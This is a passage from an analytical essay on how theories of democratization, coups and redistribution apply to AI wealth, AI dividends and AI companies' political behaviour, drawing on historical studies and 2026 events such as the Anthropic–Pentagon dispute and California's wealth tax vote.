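Acemoglu and Robinson agree with Boix that mobile wealth makes democracy safer, but they disagree about how equality affects a country that is not yet democratic. Boix argues that more equality always makes democracy more likely. *Our Argument* instead describes an inverted U, in which democratization is most likely at middling levels of inequality. In very equal countries, citizens are fairly content, and small concessions are enough to keep them quiet. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Singapore as an example. In very unequal countries, such as South Africa before 1994, the elite have so much to lose that they choose repression.

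The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about what undemocratic rule costs the rich. Boix assumes that keeping others from voting always costs them something. When incomes are nearly equal, democracy's taxes would cost them less than that, so they let everyone vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite that faces no threat rules at no cost, so it has no reason to accept even a small tax.

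In both theories, inequality makes a coup against a democracy more tempting, so the dispute has little bearing on whether benefit sharing would protect an existing democracy. The dispute matters more after a power grab has succeeded. In Boix's model, greater equality would make the new rulers more willing to give up power, whereas in Acemoglu and Robinson's it might remove the pressure on them to do so.

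### Taxing AI wealth or spreading its ownership

Raising everyone's income by the same factor doesn't change the threat of a coup, just as it didn't change the threat of revolt. If every income were ten times higher, the rich person in a normal year would save 20 in taxes through a coup and lose 30 to the disorder. But suppose AI raised his income from 10 to 100 while most people's earnings stayed the same. Voters would then want a higher tax rate. If his net tax rose from 2% to 10% of his income, its present value would be 100, a full year's income, and he would gain from any coup that cost him less than that.

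The annual tax that funds an AI dividend can therefore undo some of the protection the dividend provides. The owners are fewer and richer than the recipients, so they may also find it easier to organise.

Spreading ownership of wealth widely from the start avoids much of this problem. An owner who earns 10 and pays 2 in net tax has 8 to spend, as does one who earns 8 and pays no net tax because other people already own the assets that produce the other 2. By ending democracy, the taxed owner could save 20 in present value, twice his annual income, while the untaxed owner would save nothing. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore see more equal ownership as a way to stabilise democracy, though taking assets from their present owners can itself provoke a coup.

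Their model may exaggerate this advantage. In it, the elite can abolish taxes after a coup, but they cannot take poor people's property or tax them for the elite's benefit. A real dictator could cancel citizens' shares in AI companies or transfer them to his friends. The untaxed owner might then support a coup to take the other 2, so equal ownership removes only one of his motives.

AI could also change how much a coup destroys. In *Our Argument*, Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that owners of factories and other capital lose more from political turmoil than landowners do, because they need cooperation from workers and trading partners. An AI company that relies on its engineers, imported chips and nervous business customers could lose a lot in a coup. A company whose systems largely run themselves might lose only 10% of a year's income instead of 30%, a reduction large enough to make a coup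 profitable in the original example.

### Which AI assets can leave the country

Neither theory was developed with AI in mind, but asset specificity can be applied to what an AI company owns or depends on. Model weights, the numbers a system acquires in training, are computer files, so a company can quickly send a copy abroad, and a government would struggle to notice. Engineers can leave too, though visas and families slow them down, and no government can confiscate what they know. A company may also move profits abroad by assigning its software rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and having other branches pay to use them.

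Data centres are much harder to move. The chips inside them are portable, but shipping them in large numbers takes time, and customs officers can stop them at the border. The buildings, power stations and transmission lines have to stay. Customers also stay, so a government can tax sales of AI services even when the company reports its profits elsewhere.

In Boix's theory, a company whose value lies mainly in weights and staff can accept democracy, because voters will keep its taxes low for fear that it will leave. A company that has put most of its money into data centres and power plants is more like a landowner. It can expect heavier taxes, so it has more to gain by controlling the government. Acemoglu and Robinson reach a similar conclusion about countries rich in natural resources. Taxes distort the economy less there, so voters choose higher ones, which makes democracy harder to consolidate.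 The same could happen with AI if taxing data centres caused little distortion.

The companies might then disagree among themselves. Boix argues that workers and mobile merchants can ally against landowners, who are easier to tax. Software companies might similarly support a tax on data centres, even if the software companies' owners are richer than the data centres' owners.

*Political transition in a small open economy* (Bedasso 2014) replaces the coup in Acemoglu and Robinson's model with capital flight. Owners who leave lose whatever wealth they cannot take with them, so they leave only if the tax would cost them more. If 10% of an owner's wealth is immobile, he will leave when his net tax exceeds 10% of his income. If 60% is immobile, voters could take more than half of his income without driving him out. But this last result assumes that a coup is impossible, and an owner who cannot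 leave and faces such a tax would have a strong reason to consider one.

In Bedasso's model, very poor voters may even choose to let the rich leave and take over the assets left behind, because they may prefer a small amount of seized capital to any tax they could collect by being moderate. He thinks South Africa avoided this outcome after 1994 partly because white owners had moved some of their wealth into forms they could take abroad, while mining kept enough wealth in the country to prevent a mass withdrawal. Inequality in wages and skills was also beginning to fall, which in his view made the majority readier to compromise. International sanctions and domestic protest were also pushing the country towards democracy, so this one case cannot show how much mobile wealth contributed.

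AI assets differ from the capital in Bedasso's model because they are most valuable together. Weights earn nothing without chips and electricity. If data centres abroad are full, a company that can export its weights in an afternoon may still have nowhere to run them. A government that seized a data centre might get only the hardware if the company had removed the weights and the engineers had left. It could run freely available models instead, but these might earn much less. As long as the company needs the site and the government needs the company, both have a reason to settle for moderate taxes.

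The more easily AI wealth can leave a country, the less reason its owners have to attack democracy, but the smaller the dividend voters can collect from it. Mobility has another drawback that neither theory covers. A company that can move its systems out of the tax office's reach can also move them away from the courts and inspectors who might otherwise discover that it was helping someone prepare a power grab.

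## How well redistribution explains past changes of regime

The theories of Acemoglu and Robinson and of Boix make testable predictions about history. Threats of revolt should come before extensions of the vote, and inequality should affect how often rulers agree to extend it. New democracies should then redistribute income. Rulers should also have chosen democracy deliberately, as their least bad option. Researchers have found good evidence that threats of revolt helped to spread the vote in nineteenth-century Europe, but much less support for the other predictions.

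### Measuring the threat of revolt

If the elite respond to a threat of revolution by extending the vote in time, no revolution follows. A study that counted only revolutions would therefore miss the cases that the theory describes.

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, avoided this problem by counting revolutionary events elsewhere in Europe between 1820 and 1938. They reasoned that people learn something about their own chances from an uprising in a neighbouring country.

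Their model shows how news of even a failed revolt abroad can frighten an elite into granting the vote. Suppose each person who revolts loses 1 whatever happens and gains 5 if the revolt succeeds. Half of all revolts succeed when conditions are ripe, and none succeed otherwise. People will then revolt if they think the chance that conditions are ripe is above 40%. Normally they put it at 30% and stay at home. Then they hear that people in a neighbouring country, where conditions are similar, have seen signs of weakness in their government and revolted. If this news raises the estimate at home to 60% and the revolt abroad then fails, the estimate drops back only to about 43%, which is still high enough for people to revolt.

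Aidt and Jensen find that one more revolutionary event somewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries. It was also associated with 75% higher odds of a major suffrage reform, which would raise a 5% chance of reform to about 8%. They controlled for differences in income, education, war and much else, and estimate that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least two and a half times as much as the measured ones to explain the result away.

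Foreign revolutions could also have worked by winning people over to democratic ideas, without frightening anyone. The model also leaves out the option of paying people instead of giving them the vote. The results therefore support the claim that threatened elites gave up power, but they don't show that elites did so because nobody would have believed a promise to pay.

Researchers have used drought to study the same question in Africa, since it can set off riots unrelated to a country's readiness for democracy. According to Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points through its effect on riots. But a drought can also empty the treasury or discredit a government, and either could bring a regime down without a riot.

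### The English riots of 1830 and 1831

The most detailed test concerns Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, which moved parliamentary seats to the growing industrial towns and gave the vote to more property holders. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began the Swing riots, which spread across much of the English countryside that winter. Britain held one general election just before the riots peaked and another in the spring of 1831. The second was in effect a referendum on reform, which the Whig party supported and most Tories opposed.

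In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) mapped 2,818 riots and compared them with election results in England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot within 10 kilometres raised the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier results and local conditions. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. The riots also did not predict how a constituency had voted in 1830, so they did not simply happen in places that already favoured reform.

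The reformers' share of seats rose from 42.9% to 56.6% between the two elections. The riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%, by the main estimate. Aidt and Franck describe this as about half of the increase, although 5.2 points out of 13.7 is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large as the main estimate. One uses the walking time from Sevenoaks, the town where the riots began, because the unrest spread along the roads.

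These results show that people with property and votes became more willing to share power after seeing violence nearby. However, the labourers who rioted did not get the vote, whereas in the model of 2000 the elite give the vote to the people who threaten them. The act enlarged the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to only 4–6%, and the new voters were mostly better-off townspeople and tenant farmers. Aidt and Franck suggest that the riots alarmed voters because the labourers might have joined forces with other groups.

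A writer in the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical newspaper, had a harsher explanation in November 1831. He compared the government to a rich man who owes twenty men a sovereign each. The rich man pays the five strongest and most influential in full, then asks them to keep the other fifteen away. This resembles the bargain in Boix's model in which the rich ally with the middle class and exclude the poor. It also shows that the people who create a threat may not be the ones who benefit from it.

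Members of parliament seem to have responded to the unrest differently from voters. In March 1831, before the second election, the House of Commons approved the principle of the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. In a later study, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck examined the votes of 466 English members. They found that violence in towns had some influence, but detected none from rural violence. Petitions, peaceful campaigning and self-interest mattered more than fear of revolution. The bill created many new county seats, and members who already sat for counties were 27 percentage points more likely to support it.

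The difference may have arisen because local voters lived near the riots, while most members did not live in the places they represented. Investors also appear to have been worried. Aidt and Franck describe research by Dasgupta and Ziblatt, who found that the yield on British government bonds rose during the unrest before the act and fell immediately after it passed.

Scholars also disagree about what Earl Grey meant when he said, in a remark quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson, that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a complete change of the electoral system, including universal suffrage, not an uprising. Osborne also corrects the date of the remark, which Grey made in November 1830, in his first speech as prime minister, not when the government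 introduced the bill in 1831. Another sentence in the quotation comes from a newspaper.

Osborne's reading fits the rest of the speech, in which Grey said that he wanted to satisfy the public without endangering the country's institutions by "sudden change and violent disturbance". But in both readings, Grey hoped that a small concession would spare him a much larger one. They differ over whether he feared an armed crowd or a popular demand for universal suffrage, and a few sentences from one speech are not enough to tell which.

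### Inequality and class conflict

Christian Houle's *Inequality and Democracy* (2009) found that inequality had no overall effect on how often dictatorships become democracies, but that it makes existing democracies more likely to fail. In dictatorships, inequality may encourage both revolt and repression, as in the models, and the two effects may cancel out.

Defenders of the theories can also reply that the usual measures of inequality are the wrong ones. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of two societies. In the first, equal thirds of the population earn 2, 3 and 7. In the second, they earn 0, 4 and 8. The average is 4 in both, and the second society is more unequal. Yet its voters choose no tax, because the middle voter earns the average and would get back no more than she paid. In the first society the middle voter earns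 only 3, so she votes for a tax. A researcher who used a standard index of inequality would therefore expect more redistribution in the second society, when there is actually more in the first.

Another approach is to look for distributive conflict during transitions. Treisman (2020) reports in *Democracy by mistake* that Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found such conflict in about half of 78 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2008. Other theories must explain the rest. Even the transitions with such conflict only partly support Acemoglu and Robinson. Workers may strike over wages while the government falls for some other reason, and Haggard and Kaufman did not examine whether elites democratized to make promises of future redistribution believable.

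Dan Slater, Benjamin Smith and Gautam Nair (2014) question the theories' account of how democracies collapse. In *Economic Origins of Democratic Breakdown?*, they argue that many postcolonial states were too weak to tax the rich heavily, and that the soldiers who overthrew democracies there usually acted for themselves rather than for a wealthy class.

A defender of the theory could answer that the rich act on the taxes they expect, just as elites may grant the vote because they fear a revolution that never happens. But if a state has never managed to collect much from the rich, they need some reason to think it soon will. Evidence that they feared higher taxes, such as landowners' letters or sudden capital flight before a coup, would support the theory more than the fact that the rich were better off after it.

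### Whether democracy redistributes

Acemoglu and Robinson, with Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo, tested one of their main predictions on 184 countries between 1960 and 2010. The prediction was that countries that become democratic collect more tax and grow more equal relative to other countries. In the long run, democracy was associated with a rise of about 16% in tax revenue as a share of national income. A country that had collected 20% of its income in tax would collect about 23%. More children also went to secondary school.

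However, some measures and methods showed a decline in inequality and others did not. Acemoglu and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the causal effect of democracy, and they call tax revenue an imperfect measure of redistribution. A government can spend new revenue on weapons or its own officials instead of on the poor.

They offer several explanations for the lack of a measured fall in inequality. The data may be too poor to show one. Elites may also capture the new democracy by lobbying, controlling local police or paying armed groups, and so keep much of the power they have formally lost. This would explain why inequality tended to rise after democratization in countries where a few people owned most of the land.

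The middle class may also receive most of the benefit from redistribution. Where it was well off relative to both the wealthy and the poor, democracy tended to raise both taxes and inequality. Democracy can also increase inequality by opening better jobs to people the old regime excluded. Inequality rose in South Africa between 1990 and 2000, and Acemoglu and colleagues think this was partly because some black South Africans could now earn far more than others.

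These explanations help explain the statistics, but capture poses a problem for the original theory. In the earlier example from the 2000 model, democracy raises a poor person's income from 0.50 to 0.70, while revolt would give him 0.65. If he expects the elite to take back more than a quarter of that gain, he does better by revolting. The rich lose less from democracy when they can capture it, so they may grant it more readily, but capture also makes the vote a less convincing promise to the poor. The theory still holds if the elite capture only a little, or if the poor don't see it coming.

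Dictators sometimes redistribute too. Acemoglu and colleagues mention the land reform that the Shah of Iran began in 1963, partly to depend less on elites, and the agrarian reforms of Peru's military government in the early 1970s. A president who wanted to free himself from powerful AI companies might tax them and pay everyone an AI dividend. This would make the public richer but leave fewer rivals able to stop him from seizing more power.

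### Deliberate reforms and rulers' mistakes

Treisman examined democratizations around the world between 1800 and 2015 to find out how often rulers chose democracy deliberately. Using eight definitions of democratization, he found 270 usable episodes and drew on more than 2,000 sources to write an account of each. He then judged which of several theories fitted the evidence in each case and whether the ruler had made a serious mistake.

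On average across the eight definitions, rulers' mistakes probably contributed to 74% of the democratizations. For example, Louis-Philippe of France refused in 1848 to add even 50,000 or 100,000 voters to the electorate, and a revolution removed him. Augusto Pinochet of Chile held a referendum on his rule because he was sure he would win, then lost. In 23% of the democratizations, rulers chose democracy deliberately, without such a mistake. In the remaining 3%, they lost power without making a clear error.

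Treisman found that popular unrest came before at least three-quarters of democratizations, as the theory predicts. But only about 5% fitted the full theory, in which an elite democratizes to make redistribution believable and so prevent revolution. South Africa in 1994 was the clearest case. Elsewhere, crowds often drove out the old rulers, and their successors introduced democracy. Some protesters cared about stolen elections or lost wars. Poland's Communists even hoped that sharing power with the trade union Solidarity would help them give people less, by winning its support for painful price increases.

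Treisman counts a choice as a mistake if the ruler had a feasible alternative that would have served him better on average, given the true probabilities. This is hard to judge in hindsight. In the corrected version of the 2000 model, an elite may sensibly offer money alone and accept a small risk of revolt. A historian who studied only the cases where a revolt followed might take those choices for mistakes.

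Treisman recognises that a good gamble can fail. He had an assistant judge 14 of the episodes independently, and the two agreed closely. Because both used the same sources and definitions, their agreement is better evidence that the method is consistent than that it is correct. The study also includes only cases in which democracy emerged, so it cannot show how often rulers made the same mistakes and stayed in power.

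The 74% also includes some rulers who chose democracy in the end. For example, if a king carelessly let a rebellion grow and then granted the vote to stop it, the episode counts as a mistake. This overlap does little to help the redistribution theory, because Treisman looked for the theory's pattern in every episode, including those that began with a mistake, and found it in only about 5%.

A defender might object that he set a hard test, since he looked for protesters with economic demands, voting rights for the poor, more redistribution afterwards and an end to the protests. If elites often capture new democracies, redistribution may never follow even when fear of revolution produced the reform. Politicians may also hide their fear, or exaggerate it to win over colleagues, so their letters and speeches are uncertain evidence of their motives.

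This could help to explain why case histories support the theory less than statistics do. Treisman cites David Art's study of 16 Western democratizations, which found significant evidence that fear of revolution led to a wider vote in only two cases, and ambiguous evidence in three more. Aidt and Jensen could detect an effect across many countries and years without knowing anyone's motives. Their result may mean that fear made reform somewhat more likely, or made it happen sooner, even where it was not the main reason.

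The redistribution theory may also describe the nineteenth century better than later periods. Almost half of the democratizations between 1828 and 1926 fit at least one of the five theories of deliberate choice that Treisman examined. Among democratizations since the 1960s, he found almost none that fit the redistribution theory.

*Dynamics of Political Systems* (Buchheim and Ulbricht, 2018) covers all changes of regime, not just those that led to democracy. Of more than 300 changes between 1946 and 2010, 56% came about by revolt (including coups and struggles between factions) and 20% by peaceful democratic reform. Revolts mostly produced new autocracies, while reforms mostly produced democracies. Elites thus lost power by force much more often than they gave it up peacefully.

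Buchheim and Ulbricht's model suggests why an elite might take that risk. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Democratization or Repression*, small concessions can backfire because they look like weakness. Small reforms are also less likely to last. When they simulated the model, more than 80% of reforms that gave power to between 75% and 85% of the population had failed after 25 periods, compared with 12% of those that gave power to more than 95%.

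### How much a material stake can deter

The case for benefit sharing assumes that people consider their material stake in the present order when they decide whether to support a power grab. The behavior of English voters in 1831 supports this assumption, since they reacted when they saw a danger to property near their homes. But they reacted by accepting change, which does not show that contented people will take risks to defend what they have. Many regimes also fell after military defeats and rigged elections, which suggests that income is only one of the things people consider, and often not the main one.

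Deterrence also depends on rulers judging their support correctly, because a dividend can deter a plotter only if he realises that it has made people less willing to help him. Pinochet had governed Chile for years and still misjudged what its voters thought of him. A president surrounded by loyal advisers could be just as wrong about his officers, and might attempt a coup without realising that their comfortable incomes had made them unwilling to join. The dividend might then help to defeat the coup, but it would not have prevented the attempt.

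The argument also assumes that broad sharing can make people's stake larger than anything plotters could offer. None of these studies records what plotters offered their helpers, so none tests the assumption directly, but democracy's effect on taxes suggests how large the stake might be. The colonel in the earlier example would want about $3.3 million to join a plot. Suppose the average income in her country is $50,000 and democracy raises tax revenue from 20% to about 23% of income. If the government divided the extra revenue equally, she would receive about $1,600 a year, worth $32,000 at a discount rate of 5%. The prospect of losing it would add only about $21,000 to her price, and less after subtracting her share of the tax.

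An AI dividend could be much larger. At $50,000 a year, it would be worth $1 million to the colonel and would raise her price by about $670,000. But paying this to everyone would take as much as the whole country had previously earned. There is no historical evidence of how people, or the owners who paid for it, would behave under redistribution on that scale.

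## New elites who seek protection from the state

Redistribution may explain few regime changes partly because many people who demanded democracy were already rich. Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratisation* that these people mainly wanted protection from their rulers. A factory owner in a kingdom run by landed nobles might worry that workers would one day vote for higher taxes. But the king can already seize his factory or impose a new tax, and nobody can hold the king to a promise not to. The owner therefore wants a parliament and courts that can stop him.

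If the owners of AI companies think the same way, their wealth could make a power grab harder even if they share none of it.

### Why land and income pull in opposite directions

Ansell and Samuels divide society into a landed elite that rules, a bourgeoisie that earns most of its income from industry, and the masses. Under autocracy the elite take a share of everyone else's income and provide no public services. If the bourgeoisie wins power, it sets a flat tax that the landowners also pay and spends the money on services it values. The bourgeoisie rebels if

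p × [(a − d) × Y + V] > c.

Here p is its chance of winning and c is the cost of fighting. Y is its income, a is the share the autocrats take, d is the tax rate it would choose for itself, and V is what the public services are worth to it.

Suppose the bourgeoisie earns 100 and the autocrats take 30% in tax. If it held power, it would set the tax at 20% and receive services it values at 15, so winning a rebellion would be worth 25. With a 30% chance of winning, its expected gain is 7.5, less than the 10 it would cost to fight, so it doesn't rebel. Then an industrial boom doubles its income to 200, which makes winning worth 35. Because money buys weapons and allies, its chance of winning also rises to 50%. The expected gain is now 17.5, which exceeds the cost of fighting. The autocrats may anticipate this and share power without a fight.

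The boom also makes incomes less equal, because the bourgeoisie gains more from it than the masses do. The theory therefore predicts that autocracies with high income inequality are more likely to democratize. It predicts the opposite for unequal landownership, which makes the ruling elite richer than its challengers, lowering p, and gives the elite more to lose from a tax. Boix, by contrast, expects both kinds of inequality to hold democracy back.

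Britain and China illustrate the difference. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. It was 0.51 in Britain in 1867, the year of a major extension of the vote, and only 0.24 in China in 1880. Almost everyone in China was equally poor, and only about 2% belonged to the middle or upper class. But Britain was also much richer than China, so the comparison cannot show that inequality caused their political differences.

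Allying with the masses would improve the bourgeoisie's chance of winning, but the masses would then set taxes and would choose higher ones. The bourgeoisie may therefore prefer a partial democracy like the one Britain created in 1832.

### How the theory has fared against evidence

Ansell and Samuels tested these predictions for the years 1850 to 1993, using income data from 55 countries. They measured rural inequality by multiplying the share of farmland outside family farms by the share of people living outside towns. If family farms covered 40% of farmland and 30% of people lived in towns, the score would be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

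An autocracy at the 97th percentile of income inequality was four to six times as likely to democratize in a given year as one at the 3rd percentile. The same increase in rural inequality made democratization eight to twelve times less likely. Income inequality mostly led to partial democracy, as the theory predicts, and had little effect on moves straight to full democracy.

Ansell and Samuels also found little evidence of Acemoglu and Robinson's inverted U. When they allowed for such a curve, the estimated chance of democratization still rose until the Gini coefficient reached about 0.53, well above the average of 0.46 for autocracies.

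Their own results weaken under stricter tests. When they controlled for both country and year, neither kind of inequality had a statistically significant effect, although this test also dropped a third of the cases. In one of their main tests on data from after 1955, income inequality had only a marginal effect and rural inequality had no significant effect. They had expected weaker results for this period because fewer countries were moving to partial democracy.

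A more basic objection is that one can't tell from a Gini coefficient who is rich. Inequality might be high because independent manufacturers have prospered or because the ruler's relatives have, and only the manufacturers would want to limit his power. Ansell and Samuels reply that growing inequality in autocracies usually came from industry. Their results also held, though with less certainty, when they controlled for region and oil exports in the later data. But none of these tests identifies the rich people who were shut out of power, so the evidence that such people sought protection from the state is much weaker than the evidence that inequality and democratization are correlated.

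Critics can also ask why rich industrialists would support a democracy in which poor voters outnumber them. In a preliminary paper, *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, Ansell and Samuels (2015) answer that money still buys influence when everyone can vote. They report that democracies with more unequal incomes spend less on universal welfare, and that much public spending benefits the bourgeoisie itself. They concede that the bourgeoisie may be ambivalent about full democracy.

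Ansell and Samuels also apply their theory to the collapse of democracies. Between 1820 and 1992, a 0.1 rise in the Gini coefficient increased an autocracy's yearly chance of democratizing by 2.9 percentage points but had no detectable effect on whether a democracy survived. This contradicts Houle's finding that inequality makes democracies more likely to fail. Ansell and Samuels conclude that unequal landownership is the real danger to democracies, but their estimate for the same period is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

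Two of their qualifications matter for AI. They note that in rich countries the Gini coefficient no longer shows how large or strong the middle class is, so the historical results are little help in predicting what more inequality would do in the United States today. They also note that no country has had a Gini coefficient much above 0.7, and that they would have to change their argument if one did. An economy in which a few AI companies earned most of the income could pass that level.

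### Are the owners of AI companies outsiders?

A newly rich group has reason to press for legal limits on rulers' power if it stands outside the ruling group, if rulers can seize its wealth, and if joining them would not be an easier way to protect itself. The owners of American AI companies do not fit the first condition well, because they can already vote, go to court and spend a great deal on elections.

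AI companies, executives and investors funded both sides of the argument about regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a group called Public First spent more than $63 million to support candidates who favour stricter oversight. Its funders include the AI company Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A rival network, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million in favour of light regulation, with money from the investor Marc Andreessen and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, put more than $445 million into the election.

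This spending did not secure politicians' obedience. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's political groups were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. The owners have far more access to power than Victorian manufacturers had before they could vote, but they are unpopular, so politicians can gain by attacking them.

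### What a government can take from an AI company

A government can seriously harm an AI company without seizing its computers. The company may need permits for data centres, and 43 cities voted in the same elections to restrict building them. It may also sell to the government or its contractors.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense shows how that second dependence works. Anthropic insisted on contract terms that restricted the military's use of its AI model, Claude. Amodei was worried about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In February 2026 President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. By March the government had designated it a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The designations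 let the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products as well.

Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August a federal court in California ruled one unlawful and found that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the company might well have "noble intentions", but that the law concerns its actions, not its motives. The appeals court's ruling covers only defence work, so other federal agencies can still use Claude.

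Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied in November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

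Ansell and Samuels's theory predicts this behaviour well. A rich company faced pressure from the executive and asked judges to limit the executive's power. The dispute also shows why such a company might doubt that the courts will protect it, because Anthropic needed to win both cases.

But the judges in the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and authorised. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the special version of Claude once the military was using it, but the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. A company that can decide what an army's software will do has some power over the army, even if it uses that power to prevent abuses.

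### Law or a private deal

A company that fears its government can try to strengthen the law or make a private deal with the ruler. Suppose six companies each expect to lose 10 from arbitrary decisions. Reliable legal protection for all six would cost 30 in campaign spending and lost favours, or 5 each if they shared the cost. A private deal would cost each company 6. Sharing the cost of legal protection would be cheaper, but no company would pay 30 alone to avoid a loss of 10, and each would like the others to pay. A company that expects its rivals to make private deals will make one too.

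The deal looks worse over time, because the president can ask for another 6 next year. So companies that expect to be rich for decades should care more about the law than companies that need one permit this month. But a deal can give a company an advantage over its competitors, which equal treatment under the law cannot.

The White House accord of September 2026 has some features of such a deal. Anthropic and five other companies signed it with Trump four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is supposed to monitor its own models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and report to an independent committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law and does not set up a common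 auditor or a single method of testing.

None of these measures protects a company from the government. The signatories may have hoped for goodwill or a more lenient law later, but they may also have agreed because the accord added little to what they were already doing. Their signing is stronger evidence that they want to stay on good terms with the president than that they have joined him in anything improper.

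### The fight over California's wealth tax

Ansell and Samuels expect a rising elite to fear its rulers more than it fears poor voters. The fight over California's Proposition 40 suggests that some technology billionaires fear voters a great deal. The measure would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for healthcare. In November 2026, 52% of voters rejected it, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. The main committee against it had raised more than $333 million, almost three times what Public First and Leading the Future together spent on the midterms.

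Ynetnews' *The 'Avengers' won* reports that about two dozen of the donors or their representatives held a call every Tuesday for months to review polls and press one another to give more. The union behind the proposal estimated that the tax would raise $100 billion, so the campaign cost about a third of 1% of the money at stake. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, gave $102 million, although he had moved to Nevada in late 2025, before the date that determined who would owe the tax. He may have doubted that the move would protect him, or wanted to prevent an example that other states could follow.

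*California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*, by Dolan and Iyer, reports that Brin, who was born in Moscow, compared the tax to the society his family had left. He seems to see a wealth tax and confiscation by an autocrat as similar threats. The distinction between fearing the state and fearing the poor, which is the basis of Ansell and Samuels's theory, may matter less to the owners themselves.

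Money was not the only reason the tax failed. The Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and the state's largest teachers' association also opposed it. CBS News cites a Stanford study which found that billionaires who had already left took 30% of the state's billionaire wealth with them, and that the tax might raise only $30 billion. Acemoglu, whose models show how taxes can turn the rich against democracy, supported the tax. Many of the donors made their money in technology generally rather than in AI specifically, so the campaign is only indirect evidence about the owners of AI.

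The same voters narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on people's financial assets, business interests and intellectual property. A threatened elite might want this kind of legal limit. Only voters can repeal it, and until they do, California cannot fund an AI dividend with a new tax on people's stakes in AI companies. The state can still tax income, and voters in the same election extended a higher tax on large incomes. Washington and Colorado voters also supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and those campaigns cost far less, so the owners seem to have fought hardest against a tax on their assets.

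### Defenders of the law, partners of a ruler or contenders for power

People with AI fortunes may come to support legal limits on everyone in power. The best evidence of this would be a company defending a competitor against the government when it could instead take over the competitor's contracts. A company that sues only when it is the target, or supports limits only on taxes, gives weaker evidence. So far, in Anthropic's lawsuits and the campaign for Proposition 42, owners have sought protection for themselves.

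Owners of this kind would probably accept some benefit sharing if a legislature set the rate in advance and they could trust that the rate would not change suddenly. They might pay more if they needed ordinary voters as allies against a president, as the bourgeoisie in the model accepts higher taxes when it needs the masses to help it win. They would also have reason to support wide ownership of AI shares, because millions of small shareholders would also want to prevent confiscation.

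Alternatively, the owners may become a ruler's partners. One would then expect companies to drop lawsuits or restrictions on how the government uses their models, and soon afterwards to receive contracts, permits or rules that burden only their rivals. NDTV Profit mentions the "vast sums" that technology billionaires have spent courting Trump's favour, but this spending alone does not show what he gave in return. Owners who were partners would support an AI dividend if the ruler wanted one. It could make him popular while the companies kept their position, and he could threaten to stop the payments. The owners would have little reason to support a dividend controlled by an independent legislature or court.

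AI owners could also seek power for themselves. In Ansell and Samuels's 2015 paper, a rich enough bourgeoisie might defeat both the landowners and the masses and set up a "bourgeois dictatorship". If a company kept secret control over AI systems that the army relied on, refused outside inspection of them, or paid for candidates who promised to weaken the courts, that would be stronger evidence of such an attempt than large political donations. Donations alone would not be enough, since donors can also want influence within a democracy.

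Such owners might be very generous with income, because a comfortable public is less likely to resist them. They would be much less willing to give people voting shares, independent control of a dividend fund or capable AI systems of their own. An owner's support for an AI dividend therefore reveals little about his intentions unless he also accepts terms he could not later change.

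## Whether prosperity and equality make coups less likely

Even an AI owner who pays a dividend for selfish reasons might make power grabs harder for anyone to attempt, by making most people richer, protecting their incomes during a recession and narrowing the gap between them and the owners. These effects can occur separately, although people often group them together when they say that prosperity protects democracy. A rich country can fall into recession, and a poor one can grow quickly while its incomes become more unequal. Studies of coups suggest that recessions matter more than how rich a country is, and they disagree about inequality.

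### Rich countries and poor ones

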